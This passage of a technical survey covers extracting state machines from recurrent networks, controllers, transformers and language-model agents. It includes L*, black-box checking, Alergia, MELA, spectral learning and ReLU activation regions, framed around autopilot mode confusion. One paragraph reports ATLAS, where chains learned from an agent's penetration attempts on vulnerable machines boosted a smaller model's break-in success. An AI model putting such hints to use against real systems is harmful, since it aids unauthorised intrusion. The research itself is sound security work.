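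Real-valued probabilities rarely match exactly, so two rows count as equal if their corresponding entries differ by at most a tolerance t. Unlike the exact equality used in ordinary L*, this kind of matching isn't transitive. With t = 0.1, 0.40 matches 0.48, and 0.48 matches 0.56, but 0.40 doesn't match 0.56. The algorithm therefore groups the rows provisionally, then splits the groups until all the rows in a group match one another and each symbol leads from a given group to only one group. Even if the algorithm stops early, the machine's probabilities are within t of the network's for every prefix in the table and every next symbol. For other strings the evidence is only statistical, because the equivalence query compares up to 500 samples.

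For networks trained on three probabilistic machines with nine, five and four states, the method recovered the correct structure each time, in 15 to 73 seconds. The extracted machines always predicted the same most likely next symbol as the networks. Tables that predict the next symbol from at most the previous five got 12% to 19% of these predictions wrong, because the languages require a longer memory.

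Results were mixed on ten networks trained on languages from a prediction competition, including natural language and software. The method did best on three synthetic languages, but on six others its most likely next symbol differed from the network's 30% to 65% of the time, compared with 8% to 44% for the simple tables. In all six cases, it stopped at about 5,000 states without passing an equivalence query.

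The choice of t can greatly affect the extracted machine. On one of the synthetic languages, t = 0.1 produced a one-state machine that passed the equivalence query even though 38% of its predictions were wrong. With t = 0.05 and no cutoff for rare symbols, the machine had 152 states and an error of 9%. An analyst who wanted a short list of modes might well have accepted the one-state machine.

### Querying a controller

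L* also works with any finite set of outputs, so a controller's actions can replace "accept" and "reject", and the result is a Moore machine. Inputs are harder to handle, because L* tests every symbol in every state. With 1,000 possible observations, a ten-state machine requires about 10,000 rows. Continuous sensor readings form a finite alphabet only if someone first divides them into ranges. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* handles very large and even infinite alphabets, but it learns from recorded runs, so what it can learn depends on what those runs contain.

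L* also queries the controller open-loop, choosing the whole sequence of observations regardless of the controller's actions. It may therefore test a sequence in which the controller keeps commanding a climb while the altitude readings keep falling. Such tests could be useful for studying sensor failures, but the learned automaton may need many extra states to describe responses to sequences that would never occur in flight.

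## Learning a model of a whole system through automated testing

One way to keep L* from testing impossible flight sequences is to put the aircraft, or a simulation of it, inside the black box with the network. The learner then controls only the pilot's inputs and the weather, such as button presses and gusts, and physics determines the rest. It records only outputs, such as the mode display and the aircraft's motion. This suits mode-confusion analysis, which needs a response to every operator input and a link from each state to what the operator sees. It also works when nobody can inspect the network, as when a supplier delivers the system as a sealed unit. The drawbacks are that the learned states have to describe the aircraft as well as the controller, and that every query requires a simulated flight.

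### The parts of the setup

Engineers call this learning-based testing. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Beyond Pass/Fail*, review 52 papers on it, and most of the methods for systems that respond continuously to inputs combine the same parts:

1. A mapper, or adapter, translates between the learner's finite alphabet (its list of symbols) and the system's continuous signals. It might turn the symbol "strong headwind" into a wind speed of 40 knots, and a climb of 1,950 feet per minute into the output "climbing".
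2. A reset returns the system to the same starting condition before each query. This has to include the network's hidden state, because leftovers from the previous run could change the answer. For systems without a reset, some algorithms use a homing sequence, a series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the system has reached.
3. The learner, usually L* or one of its descendants, sends input sequences and builds a hypothesis.
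4. A test generator stands in for the equivalence query by looking for a sequence on which the hypothesis and the system differ. This step takes most of the interactions with the system, according to Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*.
5. A model checker searches the hypothesis for violations of the requirements.

*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) gives a small example with a simulated driver as the system. The mapper reduced the driver's time gap to the vehicle ahead to four levels, and random walks replaced the equivalence query. L* learned a machine with 13 states and 52 transitions, one for every combination of state and level. The machine describes what the simulated driver does, not what a driver believes about the car, so it couldn't serve as a mental model.

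### When the mapper is too coarse

Suppose an autopilot is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute and the pilot selects a new altitude above the aircraft. If that altitude is less than 200 feet away, the autopilot starts levelling off at once; otherwise it keeps climbing for now. The mapper uses one symbol, "slightly higher", for any distance up to 500 feet.

In one run the mapper turns this symbol into 400 feet, and the output is "climbing". In another it turns it into 100 feet, and the output is "levelling off". The autopilot is deterministic, but the learner gets two answers to the same query. L* can't put both in one cell of its table, and a learner for probabilistic machines would wrongly model the autopilot as random.

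A mapper that always chooses 250 feet would hide the problem. L* would produce a machine in which the climb always continues after "slightly higher", which is wrong for any distance below 200 feet. Varying the value is safer because conflicting answers at least show that the mapper is too coarse.

Adding a boundary at 200 feet solves this case and adds only one symbol. Suppose, though, that the pilot can also set the climb rate, and the autopilot levels off earlier in a fast climb, at a distance in feet equal to a tenth of the rate in feet per minute. On a chart of distance against climb rate, the boundary is a sloping line, which rectangular cells can't match. If we divide distances up to 400 feet and rates up to 4,000 feet per minute into four ranges each, there are 16 symbols, and the line crosses four of them. With eight ranges each, there are 64 symbols, and the line crosses eight. Halving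 the share of ambiguous symbols therefore quadruples the alphabet, and L* has to try every symbol in every state.

Mapping the distance divided by the climb rate would require only one boundary, at six seconds. An engineer who programmed the rule would know this, but there may be nobody who knows the corresponding rule for a trained network.

### The W-method and its guarantee

Random tests are the simplest substitute for an equivalence query. The W-method is a form of conformance testing that gives a stronger guarantee under a stated assumption. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe its test suite as

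T = C · Σ^(≤k+1) · W

C contains a string to reach each state of the hypothesis, one for every state. Σ^(≤k+1) contains every string of at most k + 1 symbols, and W contains at least one string that distinguishes any given pair of states. The dots mean that each test joins one string from each set. If the real system has at most k more states than the hypothesis and passes every test, the two agree on all strings.

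For the four-state recognizer of strings without 000, C can be the empty string, 0, 00 and 000, and W can be the empty string, 0 and 00. With k = 0, this gives the same 19 strings that L* has already tested to fill its table, so new tests begin at k = 1. The suite contains 20 × 2^k − 1 strings, which is 39 for k = 1, 20,479 for k = 10 and about 21 million for k = 20. With 64 input symbols instead of two, each extra state would multiply the number of tests by about 64.

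The number of tests matters because simulations are slow. Waga (2020) notes in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* that a self-driving car simulator runs in roughly real time, so one run takes at least several seconds. At five seconds per test, the suite for k = 10 would take more than 28 hours.

It is also hard to justify any particular k for a neural network. If a controller has a few mode variables, the engineers who wrote it can often bound its number of states by counting the combinations. For a network with ten hidden units, the same count gives about 2 × 10^96. Many of those states may behave identically, but finding out how many is the purpose of the extraction. Testing cannot supply the bound either because, as Kruger and colleagues point out, for any finite test suite there is a different machine that passes every test.

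Watrous and Kuhn's network for recognizing strings of only 1s failed on a long string after its memory began to oscillate at about the thirtieth symbol. A W-method test suite can miss such a failure if k is too small. The correct machine for this language has two states, and the suite first includes a string of thirty 1s at k = 29, when the suite contains about 3.2 billion strings. An engineer who suspected that the memory might drift could find the failure with one long test.

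Kruger and colleagues reduce the number of tests by using knowledge about which inputs always lead to errors. For example, there is no need to learn how a monitor responds to a teleporting car. In their toy version of a network protocol, this reduces seven tests to one, and in their experiments it sped up learning by one to several orders of magnitude. The W-method's guarantee holds only if the excluded inputs always lead to errors. This is hard to judge for an aircraft, because a failed sensor can report a sudden jump in altitude that no aircraft could make.

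### Black-box checking

It is natural to learn the complete machine first and check it afterwards. In 1999, Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis proposed checking every intermediate hypothesis as well, a method called black-box checking:

1. The learner builds a hypothesis, and the model checker searches it for a violation.
2. If there is one, the same inputs go to the real system. If the system also violates the requirement, the search has found a real fault.
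3. If the system behaves correctly, the counterexample is spurious, and the learner uses it to correct the hypothesis.
4. If the hypothesis has no violation, the test generator looks for other differences. Any difference goes back to the learner. If the generator finds none, the process stops.

For the recognizer, L*'s first hypothesis is a single state that accepts every string. Checking it against the property "no string containing 000 is accepted" returns 000 as a violation. The real system rejects 000, so this is a spurious counterexample to the property, but L* can use it to find the other three states without searching through random strings for a counterexample.

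Every violation this method reports is real. However, Waga warns that when the test generator finds no difference, the method may wrongly conclude that the system satisfies the requirement.

Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, measured how much time the early checks save, using 77 models of real network protocols and embedded controllers. When the complete model could be learned, black-box checking found a violation using on average 3.4% of the queries needed to learn that model. Most of the saving came from the test generator, which needed 1.9% as many queries, while the learner needed 27.2% as many.

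Thirty of the models were based on controllers from ASML, which builds the machines that make computer chips. Some of these were too large to learn completely within the budget, but the method still found 94% of the violations of their safety properties. One had 3,966 states, and hypotheses with an average of 29 states were enough to show that it violated 5 of its 17 properties. Pellen and colleagues also tested some of the systems using only their specifications, without learning a model. This found faults for only about 70% of the properties that black-box checking had shown to be violated, and took an average of 1,498 tests, compared with 260 queries for black-box checking.

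This is good evidence that a very incomplete model can help find real faults. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because all 77 systems were finite machines that earlier researchers had already learned. Even on these systems, which had up to 200 input symbols, Pellen and colleagues could run the standard conformance tests only for k up to 2.

Waga adapts black-box checking to continuous signals. Each run gets a robustness score that measures how close it came to violating the requirement, rather than just a pass or fail. If the limit is 5,000 feet, a run that peaks at 4,980 is closer to a violation than one that peaks at 4,800, so the test generator can keep varying the first run's inputs. The version that used a genetic algorithm found more violations on average than Breach, a leading tool for finding such failures. According to Rahman and Eisty, the system under test was a simulated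 automatic transmission.

### Uses in vehicles

The vehicle systems in Rahman and Eisty's review include Volvo's brake-by-wire system, electronic control units for Scania trucks, a simulator of vehicles driving in a platoon, and a driver-assistance application. Learning-based testing found faults in the brake-by-wire system. In a 2016 study of electronic control units, it detected eight of the ten errors that the researcher had inserted. But 23% of the requirements couldn't be written formally enough for a model checker to look for violations in black-box testing, and most of the others needed rewording.

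These vehicle systems appear to be conventional software. The review also covers learned systems, but these are mostly recurrent networks that classify sequences and other machine-learning models, not networks that control vehicles.

### Learning from recordings by merging states

When repeatedly querying a system is impractical or its inputs can't be chosen, passive learning can build a state machine from existing recordings instead. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The program first builds a prefix tree, which has one state for every beginning of a recorded sequence and allows only what the recordings contain. It then merges compatible states until no more merges are possible.

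Each merge can force others. Suppose the recordings for the recognizer include 000 and the verdict after each symbol. If we merge the starting state with the state after 0, reading another 0 must lead to the same state from both, so the states after 0 and 00 must merge too, and then so must the states after 00 and 000. But the recognizer accepts 00 and rejects 000, so the program doesn't make the original merge. If the recordings don't contain 000, nothing prevents the merge, which is the same problem as with minimizing an incomplete table.

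To limit the number of comparisons, the program keeps a set of settled states, which at first contains only the root of the tree. It compares each immediate successor of a settled state with the settled states. A successor that is incompatible with all of them becomes settled, and the others are candidates for merging.

Deterministic versions of this method, such as RPNI, refuse a merge after a single conflict. This doesn't work if wind or a coarse mapper makes the same inputs produce different outputs. Alergia, which Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, compares frequencies instead. If an output followed f₁ of n₁ visits to one state and f₂ of n₂ visits to another, the two frequencies are compatible when

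|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

where α controls how readily the test separates states. The states' successors must pass the same test. After merging, the program estimates transition probabilities from the counts. Hudák and colleagues use Alergia in LEXPOP, their method for extracting controllers from recurrent policies.

With few recordings, the test can merge states that an operator needs to distinguish. Suppose an aircraft levelled off in 18 of 20 runs from one state and 8 of 20 from another. With α = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.61, so the difference of 0.5 is too small to keep the states apart. The merged state levels off 65% of the time, although the original rates were 90% and 40%. At those rates, Alergia would need at least 30 runs from each state to separate them, so rare modes are the easiest to lose.

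### MELA

*Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) presents MELA, which learns both the mapper and the machine from recordings. MELA runs the system on random inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the system's output state from each numeric input. The tree's thresholds become the mapper's boundaries. For example, MELA divided the number of traffic flows in a network intrusion detector at 454 and 3,500.

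If two recordings have the same history of symbols but different outputs, MELA makes the tree deeper to add boundaries. When the tree reaches its maximum depth, MELA deletes the recordings that cause the most remaining conflicts. This removed only 0.1% of the recordings, but a conflict caused by a rare mode looks the same as one caused by noise.

MELA then merges states with RPNI and measures conformance, the percentage of new recordings for which the machine gives the right output at every step. This is stricter than counting correct steps, because one error fails the whole recording. But the new recordings come from the same random generator as the ones used in learning, so they may miss the same situations. For the intrusion detector, the new recordings were also much shorter, averaging 70 to 345 steps, compared with at least 1,400 for those used in learning.

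Ayoughi and colleagues compared MELA with a mapper that used ranges of equal width. MELA's machines had on average 49% fewer states and transitions, and their accuracy was 42% higher. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant in 9 of 15 comparisons.

One of their two test systems was a simulated autopilot for a De Havilland Beaver, which had to reach a selected altitude within 500 seconds. These are MELA's machines for it:

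| Manoeuvre | Inputs besides target altitude | States | Input symbols | Transitions present | Transitions in a complete table | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | Pitch | 53 | 3 | 106 | 159 | 100% |
| Climb | Throttle | 133 | 2 | 163 | 266 | 100% |
| Climb | Both | 53 | 4 | 125 | 212 | 100% |
| Descent | Pitch | 40 | 3 | 65 | 120 | 87% |
| Descent | Throttle | 126 | 2 | 169 | 252 | 87% |
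| Descent | Both | 40 | 6 | 75 | 240 | 87% |

The accuracy figures come from only six test flights per manoeuvre. With six flights, the share that a machine follows completely must be a multiple of one sixth, so the 87% probably includes partial credit. Each table is also between one third and two thirds empty. When a requirement concerns a combination that never occurs in the machine, MELA reports that the requirement holds "vacuously". Ayoughi and colleagues acknowledge that this can mean the system never enters that situation or the simulations didn't cover it.

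The equal-width mapper produced a machine for throttle during a climb with 180 states, 180 transitions and one input symbol. With only one symbol, the machine can't respond to the throttle and can only count time steps.

Each state in MELA's machine outputs whether the altitude requirement is unsatisfied, satisfied or robustly satisfied. The machine doesn't represent the cockpit display or an armed capture, so its states aren't modes in the pilot's sense either. The checks did recover sensible facts, such as that the aircraft doesn't reach a higher altitude if the pitch command stays low. A mode-confusion analysis would need new recordings with the pilot's mode selections as inputs and the display as an output.

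MELA also handles violations differently from black-box checking. If the model checker finds a violation in the merged machine, MELA searches for it in the prefix tree. If the tree doesn't contain a violation, MELA attributes the violation to the merging and reports that the requirement holds. Replaying the run on the simulator would be a better test, because the autopilot might really violate the requirement in a situation that the recordings missed.

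## State abstractions of transformers and language models

Merging recorded sequences works with any kind of network. Grouping or quantising hidden vectors, however, requires a hidden state that the network carries from one step to the next, and transformers, the networks behind today's language models, don't have one.

### A memory that grows with the input

A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. To process token n, an attention layer compares q_n with the keys of all the tokens so far and takes a weighted average of their values:

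output_n = Σ exp(q_n·k_i) v_i / Σ exp(q_n·k_i), with i running from 1 to n

Software can cache the old keys and values, but the cache grows with every token, and the next query may attend to any entry in it.

In *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, Mongaras and Larson (2025) work out what a recurrent version of softmax attention would require. If the weight were q_n·k_i, the layer could add each token's key and value into one fixed-size memory and apply the query afterwards. Softmax instead uses the exponential of q_n·k_i, which is an infinite series of powers of q_n·k_i, and each power needs its own memory. If a key has 64 numbers, the memory for the third power has 64³ = 262,144 rows. Higher powers contribute less and less, but a finite set of memories can still only approximate softmax attention.

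Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoid the need for a step-by-step update. They run the transformer on a whole string and treat the activations just before the output as its state. They can then apply L* and the partition method that Weiss and colleagues developed for recurrent networks. (*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) also uses L*, and describes its state transitions as a simulation rather than a true picture of how the transformer works.)

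Adriaensen and Maene trained three one-layer transformers on each of seven simple languages, and L* recovered the intended machine in 19 of 21 cases. Two of those 19 machines are misleading because they don't reflect how the transformers behave on longer strings. Both are for parity, the language of strings with an odd number of 1s. The parity transformers handled strings of about 17 symbols before making a mistake, and near the end of 100-symbol strings they were right only 46% of the time. L* still returned the correct machine for two of the three, presumably because its search compared only short strings.

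Some transformers were trained only on strings that belong to the target language. For the language of strings containing only 1s, the machine extracted from such a transformer agreed with it on every test but had no rejecting state. The extraction exposed a gap in the training data, which contained no strings the transformer should reject.

Theory gives no general guarantee that a small machine exists. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) surveys what simplified transformers can recognize. If each position attends only to its single best match among earlier positions, and has no other information about position, the transformer recognizes exactly the star-free languages, which are built from single symbols with union, concatenation and complement, without a repetition operator. They include the set of strings without 000 but not parity. Every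 such transformer can be converted into a finite automaton, so a program can check it, though this may take an enormous amount of computation. If attention instead averages over equally good matches, the transformer can count, for example to test whether a string has more a's than b's. For one version of this model, no algorithm can always decide whether the transformer accepts any string at all. It is not yet known exactly what real transformers, which use softmax attention, can recognize. They can express parity, but training rarely finds a way to do so.

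### Weighted automata

Language models produce probabilities, and a weighted automaton can represent these directly. It keeps a vector with one number per state and multiplies it by a matrix for each symbol it reads:

f(w₁…w_n) = ν M_w₁ … M_w_n τ

ν is the starting row vector, τ is a column of final weights, and the entries can be negative. Spectral learning estimates these matrices, whereas the probabilistic extension of L* identifies separate states.

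Spectral learning starts from the Hankel matrix, which has the value f(ps) in the row for prefix p and the column for suffix s. This is L*'s observation table with numbers in it. For strings without 000, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject, part of it is:

| Prefix | Nothing added | 0 added | 00 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty string | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

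The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Marcel-Paul Schützenberger's 1961 work implies that the rank of the full Hankel matrix is the smallest number of states a weighted automaton for f can have. Here the rank is 3, while the ordinary automaton needs four states, because the rejecting state's row is all zeros and doesn't add to the rank.

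The rows also give the transitions. Adding a 0 to the empty string leads to the row for 0, adding another leads to the row for 00, and a third leads to zeros. Adding a 1 to any of the first three prefixes leads back to the first row. The matrices are therefore:

- M₀ has the rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0);
- M₁ has the row (1, 0, 0) three times.

With ν = (1, 0, 0) and three 1s in τ, the string 1000 takes the vector through (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), so its value is 0.

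With measured values, small errors make almost every row independent. Spectral learning therefore uses a truncated singular value decomposition, H ≈ U S Vᵀ, which keeps only the r strongest patterns in the matrix. The diagonal matrix S contains their strengths, the singular values. If H_x is the matrix with entries f(pxs), the transition matrix for symbol x is

M_x = S^(−1/2) Uᵀ H_x V S^(−1/2)

In the example, the singular values are 2.25, 0.80 and 0.55, so all three patterns matter. Keeping only two would change one entry from 1 to 0.70.

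The decomposition usually mixes the original states, so its coordinates no longer correspond to "one 0 at the end" or "two 0s at the end". The vector can also take infinitely many values, so a weighted automaton with three states may have no short list of modes.

### One machine or a new one each time

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* proposes a way to turn a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton. The construction first rewrites attention as a recurrent network, then applies spectral learning to the network's outputs. The recurrent network keeps the logarithm g of the total attention weight so far and a running average f of the values. With a_i = q_n·k_i and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the updates are

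g_i = log(exp(g_{i−1}) + exp(a_i))

f_i = σ(a_i − g_{i−1}) v_i + σ(g_{i−1} − a_i) f_{i−1}

The published version then mistakenly divides the final f by exp(g). The correct output is f itself. For example, if two tokens have the values 2 and 4 and both a's are zero, attention returns the average, 3. The updates already give f = 3, but exp(g) is 2, so the division gives 1.5.

A more serious problem is that every step uses q_n, the query of the last token. The recurrence can't begin until the last token is known, and if another token arrives, it has to start again with a new query. For the inputs "climb, hold" and "climb, descend", the memory after "climb" depends on the query for the second token, but an automaton needs one state after "climb" that works for both.

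This transformer has one layer and no information about position, so its query depends only on the last token. A single machine could therefore run one copy of the recurrence for every token in the vocabulary and read the copy for the last token. With 50,000 tokens and vectors of 64 numbers, its state would contain 3.25 million numbers. In a deeper transformer, the query also depends on the earlier tokens, so there is no fixed list of copies to run.

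We can fill in the Hankel matrix by running the transformer itself, so the spectral step doesn't need the recurrence. But the matrix must have low rank, and even with very simple attention it may not. Suppose a layer attends equally to every token and outputs the fraction that are a's. For a prefix with one a and i − 1 b's, followed by j more b's, the output is 1/(i + j). The rank of a matrix with these entries grows with every row and column we add, so no finite weighted automaton matches this layer on strings of every length. A small automaton can still be accurate on short strings. The construction's guarantee covers strings up to a chosen length, and extends to longer ones only if they are rare.

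The Hankel matrix has a row and a column for every string up to that length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its size is:

| Longest string | Rows | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,001 | 2.5 billion |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 6.3 × 10^18 |
| 3 tokens | 1.25 × 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^28 |

The method also needs another matrix of the same size for each token. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* acknowledges this barrier, and nobody has run the construction on a real transformer. A controller with ten input symbols would need only 1,111 rows for strings of up to three symbols, so the method may suit small controllers better than language models.

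### The rank of real language models

Sampling makes it possible to study a related matrix for large models. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) used up to 10,000 text fragments as prefixes and up to 10,000 more as continuations. Their matrix contains logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) explains that if such a matrix has rank d, every other prefix's row can be written as a weighted sum of the rows for some d prefixes.

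The ith singular value fell roughly as i^(−α), with α = 0.536 for the language model OLMo-7b. When α is above 0.5, the rank needed for any given accuracy stays bounded as the matrix grows. An untrained OLMo-1b had α = 0.374, so this low-rank structure comes from training.

However, 0.536 is only just above the threshold. If the same power law continued indefinitely, the first 8,600 or so dimensions would contain half of the matrix's total squared size, and reaching 90% would take about 4 × 10^13 dimensions. These numbers are very sensitive to the exponent, but they show that even a fixed rank can be far too large for a readable machine.

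### Activations that encode beliefs

The vector in a weighted automaton has a natural meaning when a hidden Markov model generates the data. It is then proportional to the belief, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. If η is the belief and T_x contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving between each pair of states, seeing x changes the belief to

η_next = η T_x / (sum of the entries of η T_x)

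*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) found these beliefs inside small transformers. One of the processes it studied has three hidden states, but the possible beliefs form an infinitely detailed fractal inside a triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 activations to the correct beliefs, and the map's outputs formed the fractal. The fractal became clearer as training progressed and collapsed when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

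Another process has only 36 possible beliefs, several of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The transformer still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its activations matched distances between beliefs much better (R² = 0.95) than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). Climbs with altitude capture armed and disarmed also differ in state but can look the same in their immediate output. Shai and colleagues could see the 36 beliefs only when they combined the activations of all the layers, so clustering a single layer could have missed the differences between them.

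A finite-state machine can be exact for a process with 36 beliefs, but some processes with very few states need infinitely many beliefs. Suppose a system is permanently in one of two modes, and a noisy indicator shows the right one 80% of the time. Starting from 50%, readings that all point to the first mode raise the belief to 80%, 94%, 98.5% and so on, never repeating a value. A weighted automaton can track this belief exactly with two states, but a finite-state machine has to round it. If the machine merges every belief above 98% into a single "certain" state, it can't distinguish three agreeing readings from ten, although it would take three contrary readings to return the belief to 50% in the first case and ten in the second.

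Shai and colleagues showed that the beliefs are present in the activations, but they didn't test whether the transformer uses them to update its predictions.

### Markovian Circuit Tracing

Rounding may still give a useful machine. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this on processes with a known answer. The processes all had four hidden states, six visible symbols and the same transition table between hidden states, and differed only in how reliably the symbols indicated the hidden state. In the easy version, three of the four states each emitted one symbol at least 72% of the time. In the hard version, no state emitted any symbol more than 25% of the time.

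X trained five two-layer transformers on each version until their predictions were nearly optimal. He grouped their activations into four clusters with k-means, matched the clusters to the hidden states, and counted the transitions between clusters on new sequences. The transition error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rows of the true table and the recovered one, which is zero for a perfect match:

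| Source of the states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained transformer, labels shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

In the easy version, an untrained transformer with random weights did almost as well as the trained one, probably because recent symbols already reveal most of the hidden state and random weights preserve that information. The easy result is therefore not strong evidence that training created four internal states. Training had a clear benefit only in the medium version, and in the hard version the recovered table is no better than chance. The same pattern of increasing error appeared with a second transition table.

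A linear map recovered the beliefs well from the trained transformers (R² of 0.925 in the easy version), but it did about equally well on the untrained controls. Finding beliefs in activations therefore isn't enough to show that a network learned to compute them. Shai and colleagues have better evidence that their fractal was learned, because it became clearer during training.

X then swapped activations between sequences. If a cluster is a real state, replacing an activation with another from the same cluster should barely affect the output, while one from a different cluster should change it. These are the average changes in the output, again measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence:

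| Replacement | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| From a different cluster | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |

Another test replaced the activation with the centre of a chosen cluster and compared the output with the correct symbol probabilities for that state. In the easy version, the right centre reduced the error from 0.785 to 0.323, while a wrong one raised it to 0.938. In the hard version, the right and wrong centres gave almost the same error, 0.0223 and 0.0228.

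These tests support the claim that the clusters summarize what the transformer predicts next, but they provide little evidence about transitions. The activations appear to come from the output of the last layer, which later positions never read, so a swap there changes the current prediction but can't change any later state. Testing a transition would require changing something that later positions read, such as the keys and values in an earlier layer, and checking whether the following states change to match the table.

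X also gave k-means the correct number of states and used the true states to name the clusters, information that wouldn't be available for an unknown controller. Even so, in the easy version the clusters matched the hidden state only 49% of the time, though the best possible accuracy from the earlier symbols was only 56%.

### Machines for language-model agents

Agents use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. Researchers have mostly built state machines for agents from their recorded actions, without examining the network's internals. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, give each kind of action its own state, so histories that end in the same kind of action share a state. On twelve datasets, this produced machines with 7 to 43 states, which allowed at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs on average.

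Those machines remember only the last action, and their predictions are practically identical to those of a table listing how often each action follows each other action. If we applied the method to the MD-88's pilot inputs, "pilot selects airspeed" would lead to the same state whether or not the pilot had armed altitude capture. The share of allowed steps in a run didn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones, but more detailed features, such as how often a run visited each state, predicted failure fairly well.

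Cho and colleagues also built a single machine from the runs of four language models on customer-service tasks, and it allowed every step of each model's runs. They take this as evidence that the tools and prompts shape an agent's behaviour more than the language model does. But a machine built from all four sets of runs would allow nearly all of their steps anyway. Separate machines for the four models shared most of their transitions, which is better evidence for the claim.

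In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) use Alergia, a state-merging algorithm that can separate histories that end in the same action but tend to continue differently. They recorded 20 attempts by an agent to break into each of 12 deliberately vulnerable computers. A language model sorted the commands and responses into categories, and Alergia built a Markov chain from the results. One chain showed that after finding a way to gain administrator rights, the agent used it immediately only 30% of the time. A smaller model succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts without hints and in 17 of 60 with hints from the chains, using the best of four ways of giving them. The other three ways led to between one and five successes. These results show that the chains contain useful information, but hints from a chain can help even if the chain is wrong about how often the agent does something.

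*ProbGuard* (2025) starts from a safety requirement instead. Each state is a combination of the yes-or-no facts in the requirement, and the method records runs until the transition probabilities meet a statistical accuracy target. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives "authenticated" and "budget exceeded" as examples of such facts. Unlike clusters of activations, these states are meaningful to an operator from the start. But if the agent's behaviour depends on a fact that nobody included, the machine will merge situations in which the agent responds differently, and could therefore miss a hidden mode.

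## Linear regions of ReLU controllers as candidate modes

The weights of a ReLU network without memory are enough to list every way it responds. Each of its activation regions is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and has its own linear formula. These regions are candidate modes, but a network can have millions of them, and a pilot might not recognize any of them as a mode.

### From pattern to formula

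A controller with one hidden layer computes its command u from its observations x as

u = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and b₁ and b₂ are constants. The activation pattern lists which hidden units are on (1) and which are off (0). If we put the pattern on the diagonal of a matrix D, with zeros everywhere else, then multiplying by D does the same as ReLU for as long as the pattern lasts:

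u = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

The first bracket is the local gain matrix, which shows how much each command changes when an observation changes. The second is a constant offset.

The pattern also determines where the formula applies. If w_j is row j of W₁ and b_j is entry j of b₁, the region contains every x for which

- w_j·x + b_j > 0 for each unit that is on;
- w_j·x + b_j ≤ 0 for each unit that is off.

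Each inequality cuts the input space along a flat surface. Many of these cuts are usually redundant, and the rest form the region's flat faces, or facets.

With two hidden layers, the gain becomes W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. Fixing the first layer's pattern makes the second layer's inputs, and therefore its inequalities, linear in x. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025) builds every region this way, adding inequalities one layer at a time.

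### Three regions that are also modes

This controller has two hidden units and one input, the deviation x from a target:

u = −1 + ReLU(1 − kx) − ReLU(−1 − kx)

For a positive k, it has three regions:

| Pattern | Region | Gain | Offset | Command | An engineer's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | x ≥ 1/k | 0 | −1 | −1 | Saturated low |
| 1, 0 | −1/k ≤ x < 1/k | −k | 0 | −kx | Linear |
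| 1, 1 | x < −1/k | 0 | 1 | 1 | Saturated high |

The fourth pattern, with only the second unit on, can't occur because kx would have to be at least 1 and also below −1.

Here the regions are modes in the ordinary sense. In the linear region, the controller corrects a larger deviation with a larger command, and in the other two, the command stays at its upper or lower limit. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, show that two extra ReLU layers can add such limits to any ReLU controller without changing the commands that already lie within them.

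The same three regions arise if a controller chooses the u between −1 and 1 that minimizes (u + kx)². The solution is −kx when that lies within the limits, and the nearest limit otherwise. Each region corresponds to a different set of active constraints: none, the lower limit or the upper limit.

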